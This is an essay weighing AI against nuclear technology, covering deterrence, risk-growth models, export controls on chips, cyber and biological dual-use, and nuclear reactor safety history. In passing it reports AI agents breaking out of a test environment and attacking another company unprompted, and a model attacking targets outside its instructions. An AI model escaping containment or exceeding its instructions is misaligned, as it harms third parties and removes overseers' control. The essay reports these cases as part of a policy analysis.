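Even nuclear weapons have a use besides destruction, since governments use them every day to deter attacks. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes Oppenheimer's 1946 declaration that the bomb had "made the prospect of future war unendurable". If he was right, the bomb has prevented wars, and a state that gives it up may lose more than a chance to attack others. The nine states that keep nuclear weapons evidently think the loss would be large.

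Deterrence also complicates the contrast between binary and gradual strategic value, because AI that improves gradually could have its strategic effect nearly all at once. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, explains that deterrence depends on a state's ability to retaliate devastatingly after a nuclear attack. Some theorists think sophisticated AI could remove that ability by helping an attacker locate and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines and a rival's AI gets steadily better at finding them. Deterrence largely holds when the AI can find nine, because the tenth can still destroy several cities, but it may fail when the AI can find all ten.

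Horowitz and Kahn also accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI's value binary, although they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. Amodei expects large effects from a smaller lead. He suggests that a nation facing a rival with AI three years more advanced could be like medieval swordsmen facing American marines of the Second World War. In this forecast, the advantage grows gradually but still decides the outcome. The forecast hasn't been tested in a war, and Amodei's company sells AI.

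Governments have also tried to put nuclear explosions to civilian use. From 1957 to 1977, the United States ran Project Plowshare, which studied whether nuclear explosives could dig harbours and canals or release natural gas from rock. In the Sedan test of 1962, an explosion in the Nevada desert moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater almost 400 metres wide. It also spread radioactive fallout over a large area. Later explosions did release gas, but the gas was slightly radioactive and utilities had little interest in selling it. The United States abandoned the project without any commercial application.

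The Soviet Union went further, with more than 120 such explosions between 1965 and 1988. Its engineers dug reservoirs, stored gas in underground cavities and recorded the shock waves to map the Earth's crust. In 1966, they used a nuclear explosive to put out a gas well at Urtabulak, in Uzbekistan, that had been burning for almost three years. Article 5 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises the benefits of peaceful explosions to countries without nuclear weapons. India later called its first nuclear test peaceful. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions because inspectors have no way to ensure that a peaceful one yields no military knowledge.

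These programmes show that a nuclear explosive can do more than destroy, but they support the argument about how much is lost by giving a technology up. Two superpowers looked for civilian uses over three decades and found few that were worth the contamination, so the world lost very little when they gave up peaceful explosions. It would lose much more by giving up AI, even today, because so many people already use it.

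### Breadth does not limit the worst harm

A long list of benefits shows that a technology is worth having, but not how bad its worst outcome might be. Even if AI helps discover a thousand medicines, an engineered pandemic would do just as much damage unless some of those medicines treat the disease.

Horowitz and Kahn answer this kind of worry by arguing that AI is only one of several things that can make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Another is a supply of people with physics doctorates, and nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons. The comparison is fair insofar as knowledge is only part of what a weapon-maker needs. But a physicist takes years to train, can refuse to help, and can advise only a few people at once, while a single AI model can advise a very large number. Horowitz and Kahn were also writing in June 2025, when they could call it uncertain whether the danger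 was real or hypothetical. A year later, Amodei argued that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made cybersecurity risks very real, and that biological risks might soon follow.

AI also differs from tools and weapons in that it can pursue a goal through many steps that nobody has specified. A missile can guide itself, but its crew have chosen the target. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines "powerful AI" partly by its ability to take any action a person could take working remotely through a computer. Such a system would be more like an employee than a piece of equipment, and its owner would have to worry about what it might do as well as who might steal it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company without being told to.

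Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be able to control such systems by ordinary means, such as limiting their access and monitoring what they do. That may prove correct, but it depends on engineering and the owners' diligence, not on whether we call AI a tool. Jack Clark (2025) gives a reason for caution in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, where he describes something "fiendishly complex" happening inside AI systems that people can neither fully explain nor predict. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an unusually close view of these systems and also an interest in how people see them.

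### How much risk is growth worth?

If a technology brings both large benefits and a small chance of catastrophe, people need some way to weigh one against the other. The economist Charles Jones built a model of this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In its simplest version, people decide for how many years, T, to run AI. While they run it, their consumption grows at a rate g, and each year there is a probability δ that AI kills everyone. When they switch it off, both the growth and the danger stop. They choose T to maximise

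expected wellbeing = e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT).

The first factor is the chance that humanity is still alive. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c, and u(c) is the wellbeing it brings, with extinction counted as zero.

Running AI for a little longer makes people richer, which raises wellbeing at a rate of g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. It also puts everything they have at risk, at an expected cost of δ × u(c). They should carry on while the gain is larger than the cost and stop when the two are equal, that is, when

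u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a person's annual consumption. Jones takes it to be about six in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money.

If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, g/δ is ten, and people should run AI until the value of a year of life has risen from six to ten. How long that takes depends on their risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is one, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but when γ is higher, wellbeing approaches an upper limit.

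| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

People in the model with low risk aversion accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for becoming 55 times richer, but those with slightly higher risk aversion stop after a few years. Even unlimited wealth makes little difference. On the same figures, someone with a risk aversion (γ) of two should accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 14% for infinite consumption, and someone with a γ of three should accept less than 8%.

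If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is five, which is below six, so people should never switch AI on, whatever their risk aversion. The same is true if the risk stays at 1% but AI adds only 5% a year to growth.

In the model, a bomb adds nothing to growth, so g is zero and no risk from it is worth taking, at least if deterrence has no value. AI's many uses raise g, perhaps by a lot. But the decision depends on the ratio between g and δ, and knowing that AI has many uses doesn't help us estimate δ. Its uses in medicine and industry are therefore a reason to accept more risk from AI than from a bomb, but they don't show that the actual risk is low enough.

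Nobody has measured δ, and growth of 10% a year would be several times faster than rich countries have sustained. The model also treats AI as a single technology that is either used or not. In reality, governments could allow some systems and forbid others, and developers could spend money to reduce δ. A country that could keep most of the growth while avoiding the most dangerous systems would face a much easier choice than the people in the model.

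### Is delay also dangerous?

If AI cures diseases as well as raising incomes, the people in Jones's model accept considerably more risk, even if they are risk-averse. Extra money matters less and less as people get richer, but extra years of life are the same kind of benefit as the years that extinction would take away.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die of something if medicine does not improve. He deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as that of a healthy young adult. Their remaining life expectancy would then be about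 1,400 years. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone straight away, building it gives them more expected years of life whenever

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below about 97%.

This figure applies only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, and the better question is when to build it. Each year of delay means losing the people who die in that year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% today, a year's delay is worthwhile for existing people, counting only expected years of life, as long as safety research reduces that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Even someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions should therefore wait while safety research is progressing quickly. In his models, the best course is often to move quickly to a system capable of superintelligence and then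 pause briefly before fully deploying it, because developers may learn the most about safety once they have the system to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

One weakness of the comparison with surgery is that patients consent to their own operations, while a company that builds superintelligence chooses for billions of people, including children with most of their lives ahead of them and people who would never take such a risk. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out to consider only the interests of people alive now, but anyone who gives future generations much weight will accept far less risk and far more delay.

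His calculation also assumes that the extra centuries of life depend on superintelligence. If more limited AI systems could deliver much of the same medical progress, people could delay dangerous superintelligence for longer, with fewer deaths from the delay.

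## Can the harmful uses of AI be separated from the useful ones?

Governments could keep most of AI's benefits and avoid its worst dangers if they could forbid only the harmful uses. That requires either recognising harmful uses in time to stop them or keeping the necessary tools away from people who would misuse them. Both are harder with AI than with fission, although some harmful uses of AI are easier to separate than others.

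### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so knowing that one is "dual-use" is of little help to a treaty negotiator. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask why states have managed to limit some of these technologies and not others. Each side in an arms-control agreement needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but doesn't want to reveal so much that it becomes easier to attack. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the amount of information needed depends on how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones (distinguishability), and that the damage the information could do depends on how widely the technology is used across the military and the civilian economy (integration).

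They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- Physical characteristics: a warship has heavy guns and armour that a merchant ship lacks, while a dangerous microbe looks the same whatever the laboratory is for.
- Development pathways: if the civilian and military versions need the same equipment, work on one can hide work on the other.
- Deployment patterns: by the 1970s, the superpowers kept missiles in underground silos but launched space rockets from open pads.
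- Conversion speed: the longer it takes to turn civilian equipment into a weapon, the more time other countries have to notice.

Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheaply people can add another unit. An inspector who visits a shipyard to check on battleships may also learn about the other vessels there. Combining the two dimensions gives four situations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
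|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement possible with limited inspections or none (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreement possible with close inspection (nuclear and chemical technology) | Agreement nearly always fails (cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with. They split some technologies into periods because the attributes of those technologies changed, which gave 29 cases. By their own ratings, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. They already knew which negotiations had failed, so hindsight may have influenced the ratings. Rockets and satellites are better evidence, because both changed category and the same two superpowers negotiated over them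 before and after the change.

Rockets became easier to control once missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for space flight. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets looked different and stood in different places. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

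Satellites became harder to control by the late 1970s, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

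Nuclear technology rates poorly on all four attributes of distinguishability, but it has few uses, which helps explain why states accept close inspection of it. Vaynman and Volpe cite West German officials who worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal secrets from West Germany's civil nuclear industry. The officials mentioned no danger to the rest of the economy or to the army.

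### Why AI is a hard case

AI isn't among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict in their conclusion that it will fall into the worst category. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one, and inspectors would need access to its inner workings to tell the difference. Governments are likely to refuse that access because their armed forces and industries will use similar algorithms widely.

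The prediction goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They left out technologies that only support weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and they expect AI to be this kind of technology. No treaty limits microprocessors either, but that doesn't show that inspection is the obstacle, because states would gain little from such a treaty. The theory is also about agreements between states, so it is weak evidence on whether a company can stop a customer from committing fraud.

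Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on how they will behave instead of what they may possess. Each side would then watch for the effects of the other's actions and would not need to examine the other's software. But nobody could respond until the damage was done.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the idea of distinguishability to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, argues that whether harmful uses can be separated from useful ones depends on the stage considered, from a model's inputs through its capabilities and particular use cases to its deployment.

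AI's inputs are data, algorithms and computing power, which serve almost any purpose. A data centre that models the climate can also run military simulations. Hickey considers computing power the most revealing of the three, because training a leading model takes so much electricity and cooling that satellites might detect it. But this would show only that someone was training a large model. The data for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular task, would reveal more about the model's purpose. But fine-tuning takes few resources, so an army could quickly adapt a civilian model.

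The more general a model is, the harder it is to infer its use from its capabilities. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help military medics decide which casualties to treat first, and a customer-service model could analyse intelligence reports. Observers also have to test a model to discover its abilities, whereas they can judge roughly what a missile can do from its range.

A model's purpose becomes clearer once someone builds it into equipment. Hickey gives the example of the American Aegis missile-defence system, which Vladimir Putin was willing to accept in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would do little against Russian missiles. A more general model might learn to predict the paths of longer-range missiles, but the system would still need different hardware to stop them. Specialised military versions are easier to recognise at deployment, but military and civilian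 uses are harder to separate when civilian improvements go straight into military systems.

It is easiest to tell whether AI is being used for harm in the last stages, when little time is left to act. An inspector who measures uranium enrichment can raise the alarm before a country has a bomb, but an attack carried out entirely in software may involve no special equipment to inspect.

### Controlling chips and copying models

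If governments can't tell harmful uses from useful ones, they can still try to deny some people access to the technology. Their best opportunity is to control the supply of chips. Hickey notes that only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and that it has few buyers. He suggests tracking these machines, much as inspectors track uranium.

Highly enriched uranium has very few civilian uses, while advanced chips have many. The Centre for Future Generations notes that several American universities have 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research. Having a few chips is therefore no cause for suspicion, so controls have to focus on large accumulations.

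People can also use chips remotely. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia, whereas a country that wants a bomb must obtain the uranium itself. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

American policy on selling chips to China has changed repeatedly. The United States began to restrict these sales in October 2022. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that in January 2026 officials stopped refusing licences by default for chips like Nvidia's H200 and began to consider each application separately. Sellers had to meet several conditions, including shipping no more than half as many chips to China as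 to American customers.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in one quarter, but stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, whose government restricts imports to encourage the use of domestic chips.

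Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits to China. But *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, in The Indian Express, describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. If that is right, smuggling or remote access has already weakened the restriction.

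A new American rule to limit remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model.

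A finished model is much harder to control than the chips. Its weights are files, and a thief can copy them without removing the originals. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing uranium, but a similar check may not reveal that a model has been stolen.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so no one needs to steal them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, warns that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Existing controls offer little help because, as the Centre for Future Generations notes, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's export rules exempt software that is generally available to the public.

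The best open-weight models are slightly behind the best closed ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the frontier models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 in late September 2026. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of other leading open-weight models. The index measures general ability, so the gap in dangerous skills could be larger or smaller.

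Keeping weights secret doesn't prevent imitation either. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that developers extracted from American models. One method of extraction is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A company that sells access to its model therefore also sells material that helps competitors imitate it, whereas buying electricity from a nuclear plant doesn't help anyone build a reactor.

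### The same skill repairs and attacks software

Cybersecurity is the hardest case because defenders and attackers begin with the same work. Both look for a mistake in a program and confirm that an outsider could exploit it. The defender then fixes the mistake, while the attacker uses it to break in. Developers who removed this skill from a model would also take it away from defenders, such as the people who maintain hospital software.

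For a while, AI models seemed better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox within two weeks, but produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026), which the company published in April, reports that its newer model produced working attacks 181 times in a similar test.

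Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. In September, OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access to versions with looser restrictions.

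Both companies limit who gets access instead of which skills their models have. This lets defenders benefit, but each company has to decide who counts as a defender, and a small hospital is less likely to get early access than a large software firm. Defenders also lose their head start when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level hacking exercises set by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. When the institute later tested Astra without OpenAI's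 cyber filters, the model attacked simulated targets outside its instructions more often than an earlier OpenAI model had.

### Does attack or defence gain more?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled software attacks in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their model, attackers gain when both sides increase their efforts to find vulnerabilities from a low level, but defenders gain from further increases once both sides are searching thoroughly enough.

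A simplified version shows why. Suppose that a program has 20 flaws, that attackers and defenders each have a probability p of finding any one of them, and that defenders repair every flaw they find. The attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders don't, which has a probability of p × (1 − p). The chance that they have at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − p × (1 − p))²⁰.

The table gives this chance for different values of p. The last column assumes that the target installs only 80% of the repairs.

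| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Attackers' chance if the target installs every repair | Attackers' chance if the target installs 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 18% | 99% |

Better AI helps attackers at first, because defenders still miss many of the software flaws that attackers find. As AI keeps improving, defenders eventually find nearly all the flaws, which leaves attackers few to use as long as the target installs nearly all the patches. If the target fails to install one patch in five, attackers are almost certain to get in even when defenders find almost every flaw.

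The figures also support giving defenders earlier access. If defenders find 90% of the flaws and attackers find 10%, attackers have an 18% chance of finding at least one unrepaired flaw, compared with 85% when both find 10%. The 18% rises to 43% if the target installs only 80% of the repairs.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that repair is the bottleneck. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. The model had found them only recently, so that share should have fallen since. AI can also write repairs, but someone has to check them and install them on machines that may be old or in constant use. Attackers don't have to wait for any of this, so they may gain more than defenders for some time, even if defenders eventually gain more.

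### Biology allows more separation

Developers can remove some dangerous biological knowledge without making a model much less useful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering text related to biological threats out of some of the training data. The filtered models knew much less about such threats but did just as well on unrelated tests.

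The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given existing safeguards after training. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to train its safeguards away.

Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information when it was given to them, as it might be by a search tool. The models were also small by current standards, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts. Filtering can inconvenience legitimate researchers too, including those who work on vaccines. Hickey suggests giving vetted researchers or laboratories access to less restricted versions.

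The same method would be less effective against hacking. A model learns to find software flaws largely from ordinary code, which developers can't filter out without ruining the model as a programming assistant.

Biological harm also requires materials and practical skill, which a model can't supply through a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks like those needed to work with viruses. The researchers allowed 77 of them to use AI models and limited the other 76 to the internet.

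Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it (p = 0.06). Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

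The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But so few people completed the core tasks that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its results are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to more than double the success rate. It also did not test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory training, and newer models may help beginners more.

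### How the law has drawn the line

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 tried to separate dangerous models from others by their capabilities. To count as a "dual-use foundation model", a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of weights and be usable in many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards, presumably because someone might remove them.

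Officials can't know a model's abilities before developers train it, so the order instead judged models by the computation used to train them. Until the government set other criteria, developers had to report models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A few days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight "dual-use" models. The bureau later announced that it would not enforce the framework. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November 2026 chip rule formally rescinded the framework, including the control on weights.

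The United States has not restricted Chinese open-weight models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have considered making American companies publicly disclose their use of these models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

American export law now concentrates on chips and on who uses them, but the November rule makes one exception based on use, for computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or posts to customers. Claiming the exception requires filing an online report. Exporters must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. Holland & Knight warns that if the data centre can't or won't tell them enough, the government will presume that the exporters knew about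 the forbidden use.

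## Did nuclear technology become safer as it improved?

Engineers may make a technology safer in the course of making it work, even when nobody can separate its harmful uses from its useful ones. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects this to happen with AI, which he compares to the jet engine. In a Time interview titled *Yann LeCun*, he says that decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering made airliners very safe. An engine that explodes in flight is bad as well as dangerous, so engineers who improve engines also make them safer.

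In a post reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun compares worrying today about aligning superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects mistakes to hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but not to wipe out humanity. When asked in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* how to get the AI that people want, he first answered that we should make it work well and reliably. He also conceded that current generative AI is "not very controllable".

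Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also thinks that safety belongs inside the engineering. In 2015, he urged that AI students learn to consider human values as nuclear fusion researchers regard containment (Sophos News, 2015). But he concludes that developers should solve the control problem before they build AI more capable than people. In a World Economic Forum podcast, he compared going ahead without a solution to developing nuclear power without knowing how to contain it. By February 2026, he was warning that technology companies were playing Russian roulette with humanity (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

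Russell's two comparisons support different claims. A fusion reactor has to confine its hot fuel or the reaction stops, so researchers can't get useful power without solving containment. A fission reactor can produce electricity without a containment building, which is there to hold in radioactive material after an accident. If alignment is like fusion containment, developers will have to solve it to sell a working product, but if it is like a containment building, they could leave it out and notice nothing wrong for years.

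LeCun also argues that if nobody finds a way to make advanced AI safe, nobody will deploy it. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* objects that this amounts to claiming there is no risk at all. LeCun's argument assumes that developers can recognise an unsafe system, that they will all hold it back, and that it can do no harm before release. But the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 did so during a test.

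### Why a reactor can be controlled

Delayed neutrons gave nuclear engineers an advantage they did not have to create. When uranium-235 splits, more than 99% of the neutrons come out almost instantly. The other 0.65%, the delayed neutrons, come from unstable fragments of the split nuclei, which release them a fraction of a second to more than a minute later.

*Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a training handbook, gives an example in which an ordinary neutron takes 0.00005 seconds to cause the next split and a delayed one takes 12.5 seconds. The average time between generations is then

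0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.08 seconds,

which is about 1,600 times longer than it would be without the delayed neutrons.

The table shows how quickly the reactor's power would double if k, the number of new splits each split causes, rose slightly above one. It uses the handbook's figure for ordinary neutrons and the delays that *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* lists for six groups of fragments.

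| k | Time for power to double | Without delayed neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 38 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 1.003 | 5 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1.005 | 0.8 seconds | 0.007 seconds |
| 1.0075 | 0.03 seconds | 0.005 seconds |

With k at 1.001, delayed neutrons slow the rise in power enough for operators to notice it and push in the control rods. Without delayed neutrons, the power would double about 29 times in the first second. An IAEA training text says reactors would then be very difficult to control.

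The protection disappears once k passes about 1.0065, because the instant neutrons can then sustain the chain reaction without the delayed ones. Engineers call this prompt criticality. *Effect of Delayed Neutrons on Reactor Control* explains that all power reactors have safety systems to prevent it.

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost this margin on 26 April 1986. Its operators were testing whether the slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The power had dropped far below the planned level, and they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor running. In this design, graphite slowed the neutrons, while the cooling water mainly absorbed them. As the water boiled away, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. In most Western reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, so losing it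 weakens the reaction.

The operators then pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods had graphite sections at their ends, which pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction. The rods took about 18 seconds to go in fully, but the power rose to many times its normal maximum within a few seconds. The fuel also contained plutonium-239 from months of use, which narrowed the margin because only 0.21% of its neutrons are delayed. Explosions destroyed the reactor, which had no full containment building to hold in the debris.

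Soviet engineers had seen the flaw in the control rods at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it. After the accident, they made the rods insert faster, kept more neutron absorbers in the core and raised the enrichment of the fuel, which takes more separative work. These changes made the reactors safer, and the engineers could have made them earlier, but the owners didn't pay for them until the disaster forced them to. Reactors of this type went on producing electricity for decades.

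### What changed after Three Mile Island

The worst accident at an American nuclear power station was much milder. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material, and nobody died or was injured. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake after a similar valve stuck, but nobody had warned the staff at Three Mile Island.

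The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American safety regulator, responded by stationing at least two inspectors at every site and requiring plants to report serious events immediately. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share lessons between plants and raise standards.

Plants became much safer over the following decades, at least by the measures the regulator tracks. According to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, events with serious safety implications fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from over 500 a year to about 50, or roughly one per reactor every two years. Workers' total radiation dose fell by more than 80%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that the number of significant events has stayed near zero for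 more than 25 years.

The same plants also produced far more electricity. Gallier (2022), in *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*, reports that 93 reactors generated 778 terawatt-hours in 2021, about twice what the same number generated in 1985. The 2021 fleet had somewhat larger reactors, but most of the gain came from running them more of the time. Engineers measure this with the capacity factor, a plant's output as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. That share rose from 57.5% in the mid-1980s to nearly 90% by the early 2000s.

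Output did not rise straight away, however. The average capacity factor was 64.5% in 1978, the year before the accident, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. It had fallen to 56.3% by 1980 and was still only 58% in 1985, according to the agency's *Monthly Energy Review* (2009). Tighter regulation was one reason that refuelling shutdowns nearly doubled in length, from 8 weeks to over 14. Someone who judged the reforms in 1985 would probably have concluded that improving safety reduced output.

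Safety and output eventually rose together largely because emergency shutdowns are bad for both. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that these shutdowns stop a plant from selling electricity and put extreme stress on its equipment. It finds that the risk of unplanned outages fell substantially after the NRC led efforts to improve safety. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. nuclear capacity factors* credits much of the rise in output to the industry's own institute. The improvement followed an accident that frightened the industry, after which outsiders kept checking its work, and neither account attributes it simply to engineers refining their product.

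*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) offers some evidence that this scrutiny helped. Until 1975, one American agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the two roles after critics accused the agency of suppressing its own engineers' doubts. By then, reviews were already taking much longer. Reactors that received operating licences before a court ruling in 1971 had waited 21 months on average, while those under review at the time waited 46.

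Benson found that reactors whose reviews took 1% longer reported 0.4% fewer safety incidents once they were running. If that relationship held over larger differences, a reactor whose review took twice as long would have reported about 24% fewer incidents. He controlled for the reactors' age and technical features, but he says his methods cannot establish that longer reviews caused the improvement. The incidents he counted were minor, and he did not weigh the costs of the delays against the reduction in incidents.

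### Did the profit motive make plants less safe?

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers even if a reactor ran badly, but the new owners earned nothing from a reactor while it was shut. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety to keep the plants running.

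The economist Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared how safety changed at reactors after utilities sold them with how it changed over the same period at reactors that utilities kept. This design (difference-in-differences) removes the effect of improvements that all plants shared. Her measures included unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' radiation exposure.

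All of these fell at the plants that were sold, although Hausman describes the individual estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare. Research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, which she cites, found that the sales raised the plants' generation by 10 percentage points over the same period. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed the increase with more years of data.

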